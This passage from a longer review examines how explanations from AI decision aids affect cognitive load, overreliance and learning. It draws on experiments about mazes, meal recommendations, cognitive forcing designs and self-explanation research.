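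The critique *Revisiting cognitive load theory* questions whether the theory is useful in medical education and other complex domains. Clinical work lacks the tidy steps of an algebra problem, and much of what a doctor has to learn is which features of a case matter. Mayer (2009) argues in *Seeking a science of instruction*, a reply to de Jong, that teachers should design instruction using a research-based theory of how it affects learning. That is a good reason to want such a theory, but it doesn't support cognitive load theory in particular.

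The theory's strongest defence is that its main practical findings do not depend on the disputed effort ratings. Researchers established the benefits of worked examples and the expertise reversal effect from test scores. The ratings matter more in research on AI explanations, because most studies in that area report users' load without testing what they learned.

### What AI explanations do to measured load

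Recent experiments have found little evidence that adding an explanation to a recommendation tires users by giving them more to process, at least when the explanation is short.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images alone and then ten at each of four stages. The system first gave only a recommendation, then added a probability for each diagnosis, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally which marked areas were more or less certain. After each stage, the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales. The table shows the average change from the recommendation-only stage.

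| Information added to the recommendation | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Probabilities and tumour location | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| Probabilities, location and its certainty | −0.11 | +0.21 |

None of the changes in mental demand was statistically significant. Stress rose significantly when the system marked the tumour's location (p = 0.015), but this was the only significant result among six comparisons and could be due to chance. The clinicians went through the stages in a fixed order, so the effect of the explanations cannot be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. With 28 participants, the study could have missed a modest increase in load. Radiologists read such images routinely, and a novice might find the same display much harder.

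Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, studied a more general audience. Their 213 participants had up to five attempts per egg to make a perfect soft-boiled egg by adjusting six settings on a simulated cooking machine. An AI system recommended starting values that needed correcting. Everyone cooked three eggs with the recommended values alone, then three with an explanation as well, shown to one group as a bar chart, to another as a list of rules and to the third as text.

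Participants succeeded with 29% of the eggs before they had explanations and 54% afterwards. Their ratings of mental demand, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 64.8 to 58.6, with declines in all three groups. Effort ratings fell by a similar amount, but the overall load index did not change significantly. The three formats did not differ detectably in success or in load.

The content of the explanations partly accounts for the lower demand. One explanation advised users to leave four of the six settings alone and adjust the other two within stated ranges, which reduced the number of interacting elements from six to two. This narrowed the user's search, so the explanation worked partly as extra advice.

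The order of the tasks makes it hard to say how much the explanations contributed. The eggs without explanations always came first, so by the second block people had practised on at least three eggs. They had also begun to succeed more often, which may make a task feel easier in retrospect. This problem affects the finding about format less, because the researchers assigned the formats at random. But that finding applies to explanations that are short, true and nearly identical in content, and format may still matter for a chart of eight or eleven weights. Chakraborty and colleagues also did not have people cook eggs without the AI afterwards, so the study cannot show whether users learned anything about the machine.

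Cau and Spano found that an AI's stated confidence can affect cognitive load more than its explanations do. Their 288 participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications without AI, with an AI prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. They rated the difficulty of each decision on a seven-point scale. High AI confidence lowered the difficulty ratings by an estimated 0.41 and multiplied the odds of agreeing with the AI by about 3.4. One of the explanations, a chart of signed weights, did not reliably make decisions more accurate.

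The loans that Cau and Spano chose show why a feeling of ease can mislead. The AI was right about two of the four loans on which it reported high confidence and three of the four on which it reported low confidence, so its confidence was no sign that it was right. People still found the high-confidence decisions easier, and they could feel this way without understanding lending any better.

### How long an explanation should be

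If short explanations leave out what readers need and long ones overload them, a length in between should work best. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report such a result in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an AI's step-by-step analysis and conclusion, and asked whether the AI's response was correct. In seven of the responses, the researchers had changed the conclusion to an incorrect one and left the reasoning intact.

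| Length of the AI's response | Errors people caught (95% interval) | Correct responses people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

People seem to catch errors much better with medium-length responses, but the evidence is weak. Friedman and colleagues sorted existing responses of 42 to 150 words into thirds by length, rather than writing three versions of each, so the questions differed between lengths. There were only seven errors in all, so each figure in the middle column depends on two or three questions. The intervals are also wide. A person who guesses will catch half of the errors, so 54% is close to guessing. People did worse than that with the short and long responses because they tended to go along with the AI.

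The planted errors also make this an unusual test of load, because to catch one, a reader had to compare the conclusion with the reasoning above it and notice the conflict. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine until a switch at the end. Others trusted the steps and deferred to the conclusion. Friedman and colleagues suggest separating the reasoning from the conclusion on the screen so that such conflicts stand out. They did not measure load or reading time, so the explanation that long responses overwhelmed people remains a guess.

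Data from everyday use also suggest that no single response length is best. Wang and colleagues analysed more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health with ChatGPT and Gemini. They counted how often users repeated a request or asked for clarification after a misunderstanding, as signs that a response was hard to use. Longer responses were not consistently harder to use. In shorter responses, more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as responses grew longer. These data cannot establish causes, because people who ask difficult questions get different answers from people who ask easy ones. The counts also exclude users who gave up without asking again.

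The shortest display is not necessarily the most useful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares forms of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its predictions answered 48.5% correctly, and people who also saw probabilities, which take very little effort to read, answered 47.0% correctly. With written explanations from a language model, people answered 72.5% correctly, though they corrected only 47.5% of the AI's errors. When a question depends on an argument, readers need to see the argument, so the extra reading was worth the effort.

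### A physics course with three kinds of material

Hahn and colleagues measured load and learning together. Their 86 participants were physics students at the University of Göttingen, who worked on a problem about Gauss's law, which relates the electric field through a closed surface to the charge inside it. The researchers assigned nine tutorial groups at random to three kinds of material:

- a static worked example, a document with the full solution, short conceptual explanations and questions for the student to answer
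- an AI worked example, in which a chatbot presented the same solution and questions, discussed the student's answers and replied to further questions
- the ordinary lecture script

Students took the same concept test before and right after the session. Because the two worked examples had the same content, the difference in test results between them shows what the conversation added.

| Material | Before | After | Normalized gain |
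|---|---|---|---|
| AI worked example | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Static worked example | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Lecture script | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Students with the AI worked example gained the most, but the gains did not differ significantly between the three materials (p = 0.07). The advantage may be real, but the study was too small to tell. It may also reflect the AI group's lower starting point. The analysis treats students as independent although they came from only three tutorial groups per material, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Students answered the same questions again after about 45 minutes, so some of the improvement in every group probably came from having seen them before.

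The load ratings followed the pattern the theory predicts. Students with the AI worked example reported the least extraneous load and the most germane load, and students with the script reported the reverse. The only clear difference between any two groups was in germane load, which was 0.63 standard deviations higher in the AI group than in the script group (p = 0.046). Given how the questionnaire defines germane load, this means the AI group felt more strongly that the session had helped them understand. Students also found the AI version easier to use than the script.

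Four weeks later, 57 of the 86 students took the test again. Those who had used the static worked example scored 0.81, the AI group 0.72 and the script group 0.65. The static group's lead over the script group was significant, but the static group was already ahead before the session, and the researchers could not control which students came back or what they studied in between. The conversation had no detectable lasting advantage over a document with the same steps.

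The students could choose their material for a later homework problem on a related law. Of the 46 who had taken part in the first session, most used only the static example, and none of those who had worked with the chatbot earlier used only the AI version. Hahn and colleagues suggest that students wanted the complete solution with as little interaction as possible, though they did not ask the students for their reasons.

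### Why lower load is not learning

A low rating of mental demand has several possible causes. A dietitian who reads the line about avocados and grasps it at once will report little effort, and so will someone who clicks on the marked salad without reading the line, because ignoring an explanation takes almost no effort.

Experiments that measure both cognitive load and performance show that one can change without the other. In *Effects of worked examples and algebra problem-solving skill*, 63 students did homework either by studying worked examples or by solving many problems. During practice, worked examples reduced both errors and reported effort among students of moderate skill, reduced only effort among the most skilled, and reduced neither among the least skilled. On the test afterwards, the students who had studied examples reported less effort but made no fewer errors.

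Wang and colleagues cite a study of note-taking in which a highly automated AI assistant reduced people's immediate effort but also their later comprehension and retention. People who got intermediate help stayed more engaged. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulty" for effort that makes practice harder but improves later performance. A designer who treats every drop in reported effort as an improvement will remove this kind of effort along with effort that doesn't help people learn.

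Load ratings are more informative alongside a test that users take without AI help. If users report heavy demand and learn nothing, overload is a plausible cause, and grouping the eight loan weights or moving the labels onto the chart may help. If they report little demand and learn nothing, a simpler explanation is unlikely to help. Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned hardly more from meal recommendations with one-sentence explanations than from questions without AI help. A sentence about avocados contains few interacting elements, so it probably did not overload them. This makes it more likely that they did not think about the sentence or did not reason with it.

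## Why users accept advice without examining it

The second premise is that the user thinks about the explanation. This requires deliberation, which means weighing advice against the problem and one's own knowledge before deciding. A person who deliberates over the two meals checks the salad for avocado, considers whether there is enough to outweigh the mayonnaise in the sandwich, and only then accepts or rejects the program's choice.

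### Recognising deliberation

Researchers cannot see deliberation directly, and the behaviour they can see is an imperfect guide to it. A person comparing a salad with a sandwich may spend a minute on the page because they are weighing the avocado against the mayonnaise, or only because the text is long. Distrust can also look like careful thought, but someone who believes that such programs are useless can reject every suggestion without considering any. Disagreement with the AI is not reliable evidence of deliberation either. Someone who has always assumed that salads are lean will choose the sandwich as the fattier meal whatever the program displays, while someone who thinks hard about a correct suggestion will usually agree with it.

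Accepting right advice more often than wrong advice is a more useful sign that people examined the explanation, but it is not proof, because people who already know the answer can spot bad advice without reading the explanation. Some recent experiments have therefore also recorded what people open, look at or notice.

### How closely people read explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants studied a table of data about each student, chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation of which facts had most influenced the suggestion, presented as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases.

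In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The test was a hard one, because the case was the easiest of the set and the instruction was shown only to people who had already chosen the answer the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases, and about half as long on it when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

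Final choices that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, against 66.8% for those that took more than twenty, probably because people decide easy cases quickly. Longer reading did not reliably mean better judgement. People took about four times as long over a text explanation as over a bare suggestion, but the texts persuaded participants with no previous AI experience without helping them tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with them, these participants switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% of the time if it was wrong. People with AI experience did somewhat better, switching 51% and 37% of the time. These subgroup figures are descriptive, and the groups are small.

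Professionals can also take in an explanation without using it to check the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 16 hospital staff wore eye-tracking glasses while they reviewed suggested changes to a shift plan. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up such plans regularly. Each participant saw six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

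When the advice came with reasons, the median share of viewing time that participants spent on the list of advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. They accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions, compared with 4.44 without reasons. Three people did not notice the reasons. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations reassured people and partly replaced their own checking of the plan. The data fit that conclusion, but extra text in one part of a screen draws some attention there anyway. The study also did not measure whether people accepted good suggestions and declined bad ones.

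People do check AI advice when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Sun and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents that they could open by clicking beside the verdict. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, where AI answers linked to outside web pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked.

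Explanations made participants less likely to open all the documents. Among those who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also had written explanations. Participants followed the AI 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the explanations made no detectable difference to how often they followed it. Participants who trusted the AI less reported using the documents more.

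Warren and colleagues designed the task to focus people on the AI. Participants chose between using its prediction and doing more research, so they could turn down a wrong verdict without knowing the right one. Opening a document also does not show that a person read it closely. Still, the result shows that people sometimes look beyond an AI's answer, and it raises the question of what makes them do so.

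### A sign of competence or a choice about effort

One account is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) starts from the theory that people make most decisions by mental shortcuts and rarely think analytically, because it takes effort. Someone who sees dozens of recommendations is therefore unlikely to analyse each one. They form a general impression of how good the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow its advice. An explanation beside each recommendation improves that impression even if the person doesn't read it.

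Research on empty explanations supports this account. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger use a photocopier when the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason. A 2019 study of a recommender system found that uninformative explanations raised trust nearly as much as real ones.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, perhaps without being aware of it. On their cost-benefit account, people accept advice unexamined when checking costs too much for what it is likely to gain. A simplified calculation shows the idea. If checking always exposes an error and leads to the right answer, then

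expected gain from checking = chance that the AI is wrong × value of a right answer

If an AI is right four times in five and a user earns 50 cents for each right answer, checking the AI's answer is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average. If the reward is one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would make much effort for that. In practice, professional pride and the harm an error would do also encourage checking, while the time and boredom involved discourage it.

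Users may accept advice because they take an explanation as a sign of competence, or because they decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Both accounts can be true, since a person who decides not to check still has to choose, and the presence of a reason may sway the choice. But the accounts lead to different predictions. If an explanation works as a sign of competence, even an unreadable one should make people more likely to follow wrong advice. If people are weighing effort, an unreadable explanation should make no difference, and one that makes errors easy to see should reduce overreliance.

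### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could find the mistake. In others, it gave the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which participants had to trace on the maze themselves.

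The researchers varied the effort of solving the maze by changing its size from 10 by 10 squares (easy) to 25 by 25 (medium) and 50 by 50 (hard). They varied the effort of checking by changing the form of the explanation, and the benefit by paying a bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per maze solved. The table shows the differences between conditions in how often people accepted wrong suggestions, in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points. An interval that excludes zero indicates a clear difference.

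| More overreliance with | Than with | Mazes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes | Easy mazes | Suggestion only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Suggestion only | Highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Suggestion only | Highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Suggestion only | Highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions | Highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
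| Written directions | Highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| $0.01 bonus | $0.50 bonus | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The results mostly fit this account. People accepted more wrong suggestions when mazes were harder to solve alone. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no detectable difference in easy ones, where it saved little effort. The predicted benefit for medium mazes did not reach the researchers' threshold. A larger bonus also made people more careful. In a small exploratory test, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

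Another experiment used credits to measure how much people valued avoiding the effort. Participants chose between solving a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer. The credits offered with the explanation rose or fell after each choice until the participant had almost no preference between the two options. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

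Vasconcelos and colleagues found that adding written directions to an AI's suggestion neither increased nor reduced overreliance. This is evidence against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, but the experiments did not fully test it. The team had deliberately removed features that might raise trust, and participants had practised on mazes where they saw the AI make mistakes.

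Mazes also suit the cost-benefit account unusually well, because a path that crosses a wall is plainly wrong, while a statement about avocados can be true even when the recommendation is wrong. The researchers had previously begun similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early when the effects appeared small. They suspect that skimming five paragraphs was too easy for an explanation to save much work.

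On the second premise, the maze experiments show that inattention is not a fixed habit. People examine an explanation more when checking is easier or when they have more to gain from a right answer. The fact-checking results are consistent with this, since the documents were one click away. But easier checking may not help people learn. Checking whether a highlighted line hits a wall takes much less skill than finding a way through the maze, and the researchers did not test whether people got better at solving mazes alone.

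### Making people think first

A designer can also try to make users deliberate by adding a step that they have to complete before accepting advice. This is cognitive forcing, and it comes from safety-critical work such as medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions of it:

- **Answer first.** The person gives an answer alone, then sees the AI's recommendation and explanation and can change the answer. The hope is that someone who finds that the AI disagrees will want to know why.
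- **Wait.** A message says that the AI is processing the image, and the advice appears after 30 seconds. In the meantime, the person may form a guess to compare it with.
- **Ask for advice.** The recommendation and explanation stay hidden until the person clicks a button to see them. Someone who has chosen to see the advice may pay more attention to it.

In the experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates. Some participants had no AI, some saw ordinary recommendations with explanations, and some used one of the forcing designs. Most took part in two different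 conditions.

The table shows how often people picked out the right ingredient to replace, and what they did when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Explained recommendation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake, AI wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

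The three forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the proportion of right answers when the AI was wrong. They did not make people more accurate overall because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, they also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right. The designs did not differ significantly from one another. On a stricter measure that covered the whole task, including the choice of replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change.

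People rated the designs that forced extra thought as more complex than ordinary explained recommendations, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people tended to do better on the meals that the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system less. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore easily drop the version that best protects people from the AI's errors.

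The effect of the extra step also depends on what people think about during it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse.

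### Need for cognition

People differ in their need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, and so in how willing they are to make the effort to examine advice. Psychologists measure this tendency by having people rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. The ratings measure motivation, not intelligence or knowledge. In earlier research, high scorers sought out more information and processed it more deeply, while low scorers relied more on surface cues, such as whether the source was famous.

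Buçinca and colleagues used a four-item version of the questionnaire and divided their participants at the median score. Among people high in need for cognition, forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among people low in it, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups.

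The evidence for a wider gap is not strong. One significant drop and one non-significant drop do not establish that the drops differ. When the AI was wrong, both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The groups differed more clearly on the whole task, where only the high group improved significantly. The high group also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations, while the low group rated the two about the same.

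Enjoying thinking did not protect people from bad advice. With ordinary explained recommendations, people with a high need for cognition followed the AI's wrong choices more often than people with a low need for cognition (77% against 50%), while the low group made more mistakes of their own. In the hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign that need for cognition changed how much an explanation helped. Designers therefore cannot yet use a user's need-for-cognition score to predict with much confidence which design will make that user deliberate.

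### Less overreliance without learning

When the AI was wrong about the meals, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with forcing and 8% with ordinary explanations. The people with no AI could not have learned from its advice, so forcing may have worked largely by letting people fall back on what they already knew. That would protect them from errors without adding to their knowledge.

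In an invented example, two people each answer eight questions about meals with help from a program that is wrong about two of them. Each would get four right without it. The first accepts every suggestion. The second answers before seeing the advice, never changes an answer, and happens to be right about both meals the program gets wrong. Neither thinks about the explanations, and both then take a test on eight new meals without the program.

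| | Accepts every suggestion | Never changes an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Score with the program | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Score afterwards, unaided | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

By the usual measure, the second person shows no overreliance. But the program corrected four wrong answers from this person and gave reasons each time. The person ignored all four corrections and so missed four chances to learn something about fat.

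Many people keep their own answer even when the AI correctly contradicts it. In the experiment on student dropout, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer only 48% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they still switched 34% of the time. The longer they had spent on their own answer, the less likely they were to give it up. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people become attached to an answer they have thought about, and ask whether having people answer first reduces overreliance partly by making them too sceptical of good advice. They did not assign how long people thought, so confidence is another possible cause, since people may spend longer on an answer they have good reasons for.

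Answering first could still help people learn, because it shows them where they and the AI disagree. Some designs build on this by explaining why the AI's answer is better than the user's. But answering first does not by itself make people consider why their answer was wrong, and a later answer-first design for meal questions did not teach people about nutrition. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure what their participants could do alone afterwards. A three-phase test could show whether deliberation had taught them anything, especially on the kinds of question that they first got wrong and the AI got right.

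## Self-explanation and active study

A person can give the line about avocados their full attention and still not use it. The third premise is that they also have to reason with it, first about the two meals in front of them and later about new ones. Educational psychologists study this reasoning as self-explanation, in which learners work out for themselves why a step or answer is right.

### Students who explained to themselves

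In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues followed eight students through the opening chapters of a mechanics textbook. The students first learned the material well enough to answer questions on it. They then read three worked examples line by line, saying aloud what they understood, and went on to solve 19 problems. The four who did best on the problems scored 82%, and the other four scored 46%. In the version published in 1989, the better four had given an average of 15.3 explanations per example and the others 2.8.

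The better four started out knowing no more of the relevant physics than the others. When the students stated Newton's three laws of motion in their own words before studying the examples, both halves of the group gave an average of 5.5 of the laws' 12 ideas. While studying the examples, the better students voiced three further ideas each, and the others almost none. The better students also said far more often that they did not understand something (9.3 times per example, against 1.1 for the others). One line is an unexplained instruction to treat the knot where three strings meet as "the body". Three of the better four said that this puzzled them, and none of the others did.

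A study of eight people, grouped by their final scores, cannot establish that explaining caused the better results. The better students spent nearly twice as long on each example, and keen students might both explain more and solve more.

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested whether prompting students to explain a text to themselves causes them to understand it better. They gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence textbook passage on blood circulation. Fourteen students explained each sentence to themselves aloud, and ten read the passage twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the explainers and 22 among the rereaders. On the hardest questions, which required inferences that the text did not supply, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the rereaders 12.5. Students with high and low school-achievement scores gained about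 equally from the prompts.

The rereaders read the text twice to equalise study time, but they took 1 hour 6 minutes on average and the explainers took 2 hours 5 minutes. The researchers also asked the explainers what 22 parts of the system were for, which may have directed them to the points that mattered. Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995) tested the causal claim differently, by training beginners in programming to use strategies that successful students had used, including self-explanation. The trained students improved more than a control group.

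Later experiments mostly agree. A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, summarized for teachers in Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), pooled 64 studies and found that prompts to self-explain improved learning by 0.55 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.72 where the explainers took longer than the comparison group and 0.41 where the times were similar. That difference was not statistically significant, but extra study time may account for part of the effect.

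The type of prompt may matter too. According to Clearing House Unterricht, prompts to explain the meaning of a concept had an average effect of 0.87, and prompts to justify someone else's decision had an effect of 0.43. Trying to work out why an AI chose the salad is an example of justifying someone else's decision. Choosing an explanation from a list had an effect of 0.24, but only two studies tested it.

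### Filling gaps and repairing mistakes

Suppose a 10-newton weight hangs by a string from a knot. Two more strings run from the knot up to the ceiling, string A at 30° to the horizontal and string B at 45°. How hard does each upper string pull? A textbook might print this solution:

1. Consider the knot.
2. Sideways pulls: 0.866A = 0.707B
3. Upward pulls: 0.5A + 0.707B = 10
4. So A = 7.3 newtons and B = 9.0 newtons.

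The solution gives no reason for choosing the knot or for setting the sideways pulls equal. A student can fill this gap by inferring that all three strings meet at the knot, that the knot is at rest, and that the pulls on an object at rest cancel out. That student can then solve a problem about a balloon held down by three ropes, which looks quite different but also has a knot at rest. A student who only learned the four lines of the solution may not know where to begin.

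Textbooks leave many such gaps. Chi and colleagues cite an analysis that found a physics text supplied only 50–60% of the rules students needed to solve its problems.

The other proposed mechanism is that students repair their own mistaken models. Suppose a student believes that the upper strings simply share the weight, so that their pulls add up to 10 newtons. The pulls in line 4 add up to 16.3. A student can easily read past this, but one who tries to explain the numbers will notice the conflict. The strings also pull sideways against each other, and only the upward parts of their pulls, 3.7 and 6.3 newtons, add up to the weight.

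Chi and colleagues recorded a repair of this kind in the circulation study. One student had believed that blood goes from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart, he explained to himself that it has to pass through the heart again before going to the body, which corrected his model. By the end, 8 of the 14 explainers had a fully correct model of the circulation, compared with 2 of the 9 rereaders who had started without one.

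About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong, yet these errors did not seem to harm learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that later sentences in the text contradicted the errors and gave students a chance to correct them. Users of the meal program may lack this protection. If someone wrongly concludes that all green vegetables are fatty, the next screen may be about an unrelated food and leave the error uncorrected.

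### The ICAP scale

In 2014 Michelene Chi, who led both studies, and Ruth Wylie arranged learning activities on a scale called ICAP, for interactive, constructive, active and passive. They predict that learning deepens as activities move from passive to interactive. The table applies the scale to the meal program.

| Mode | What the learner does | Example with the avocado line |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes in the material | Reads the line |
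| Active | Handles the material without adding to it | Highlights the line or repeats it word for word |
| Constructive | Produces ideas that the material did not contain | Works out that a burrito with guacamole is probably fatty |
| Interactive | Exchanges ideas with a partner, with both contributing | Suggests that the mayonnaise may outweigh the avocado, and discusses portion sizes with a chat assistant |

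A program that shows a reason and requires only a click lets its users remain passive. According to the ICAP framework, making the reason clearer or more persuasive won't change that, so designers should expect more benefit from getting users to add something of their own.

The ICAP scale has limits as a guide to AI advice. It classifies visible behavior, so it can miss the silent reasoning of someone who seems to be only reading. In the circulation study, two of the ten rereaders drew 21 and 17 diagrams, which Chi and colleagues took as a sign that they were explaining the text to themselves unprompted. Typing to a chatbot does not count as interactive if the user contributes no ideas. The scale also does not account for whether a learner is ready for the more demanding modes. Beginners often lack the knowledge to construct a correct explanation, which is why they tend to benefit from worked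 examples. Hahn and colleagues' physics experiment also did not clearly support ranking the interactive mode above the constructive one, since discussing the questions with a chatbot brought no significant advantage over answering them on paper.

### Why other people's explanations often fail

Self-explanation could help students by adding missing information, which a teacher could also supply, or through the act of explaining itself. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities, and its preliminary results favoured producing explanations over receiving them. In Bisra and colleagues' meta-analysis, self-explanation had an advantage of 0.67 standard deviations over no additional explanation, and 0.35 over explanations that a teacher or text provided. Provided explanations therefore seem to bring some of the benefit, but not all of it.

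Studies of students working in small groups show a similar contrast. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 such studies, in which students who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving such explanations was seldom related to achievement. The first finding is weak evidence that giving explanations helps, because stronger students probably give more of them. The second is more informative, because it means that much of the explaining had little measurable effect on the listeners.

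Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl reviewed the reasons in *Why Instructional Explanations Often Do Not Work* (2008). They concluded that explanations from teachers and textbooks work best under four conditions, all of which a decision aid can easily fail to meet:

- The explanation fits what the learner already knows. The avocado line is no use to a dietitian, and a page about fatty acids is no use to most other people.
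- It concentrates on concepts and principles. "Many nuts, seeds and a few fruits store oil" applies to more meals than a fact about avocados does.
- It connects with what the learner is doing at the time. A reason is more useful to someone who has just wondered how a salad could be fatty.
- It does not replace the learner's own reasoning. When the program has already marked the salad, the user has no need to work out what the avocado implies.

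Even an explanation that learners have to request can discourage them from reasoning. In a 2006 experiment by Silke Schworm and Renkl, students who received only prompts to self-explain did better than students who received the same prompts and could also request a ready-made explanation. The researchers argued that having the explanation available reduced students' incentive to make an effort.

Adding detail does not solve the problem either. Chi and colleagues note that the circulation passage stated the purpose of only 11 of 22 parts, and that a text spelling out every relation between the parts would be "ridiculously long". Such a text would also exceed the limits of working memory. A teacher's explanation is most clearly worthwhile when learners have tried and failed to explain something, or have settled on a wrong explanation and have no way to detect the error.

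### Explanations phrased as questions

An AI system can also phrase its explanation as a question. Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), with 204 people who judged whether statements about divisive topics were logically sound. For an invented statement such as "My cousin went vegan and fell ill, so vegan diets are dangerous," an ordinary explanation might be that one case does not show what happens in general. The question version might be "If one person falls ill on a vegan diet, does it follow that the diet is dangerous?"

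People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw ordinary explanations or got no help from the AI. The result fits the ICAP prediction, since a question leaves the last step to the reader. However, a question like the one about the vegan diet also hints that something is wrong, so people could have improved by taking the hint. The AI in the experiment was always correct, but a misplaced question might make people doubt a sound argument. People also made these judgements with the AI's help, so it is unclear whether they would spot similar flaws without it.

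### Thinking aloud to a chat assistant

Chat assistants let users decide how much of the reasoning to do themselves. In the Othello experiment by Li and colleagues, players gained no reliable advantage once the assistant was gone. The researchers also analyzed what 111 players typed to the assistant, having first done the same with 139 players of Connect Four, a game won by lining up four discs. Players finished a game from a set position with the assistant, then played one or two similar positions alone. The researchers told the assistant to coach players but give answers on request, and supplied it with the best next move each time.

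A panel of language models labelled each message. For example, "What should I do now?" is a request for the answer, while a message explaining that the player ruled out a move because the opponent could then block a diagonal is thinking aloud. The panel agreed with a human coder almost perfectly on requests and moderately well on thinking aloud.

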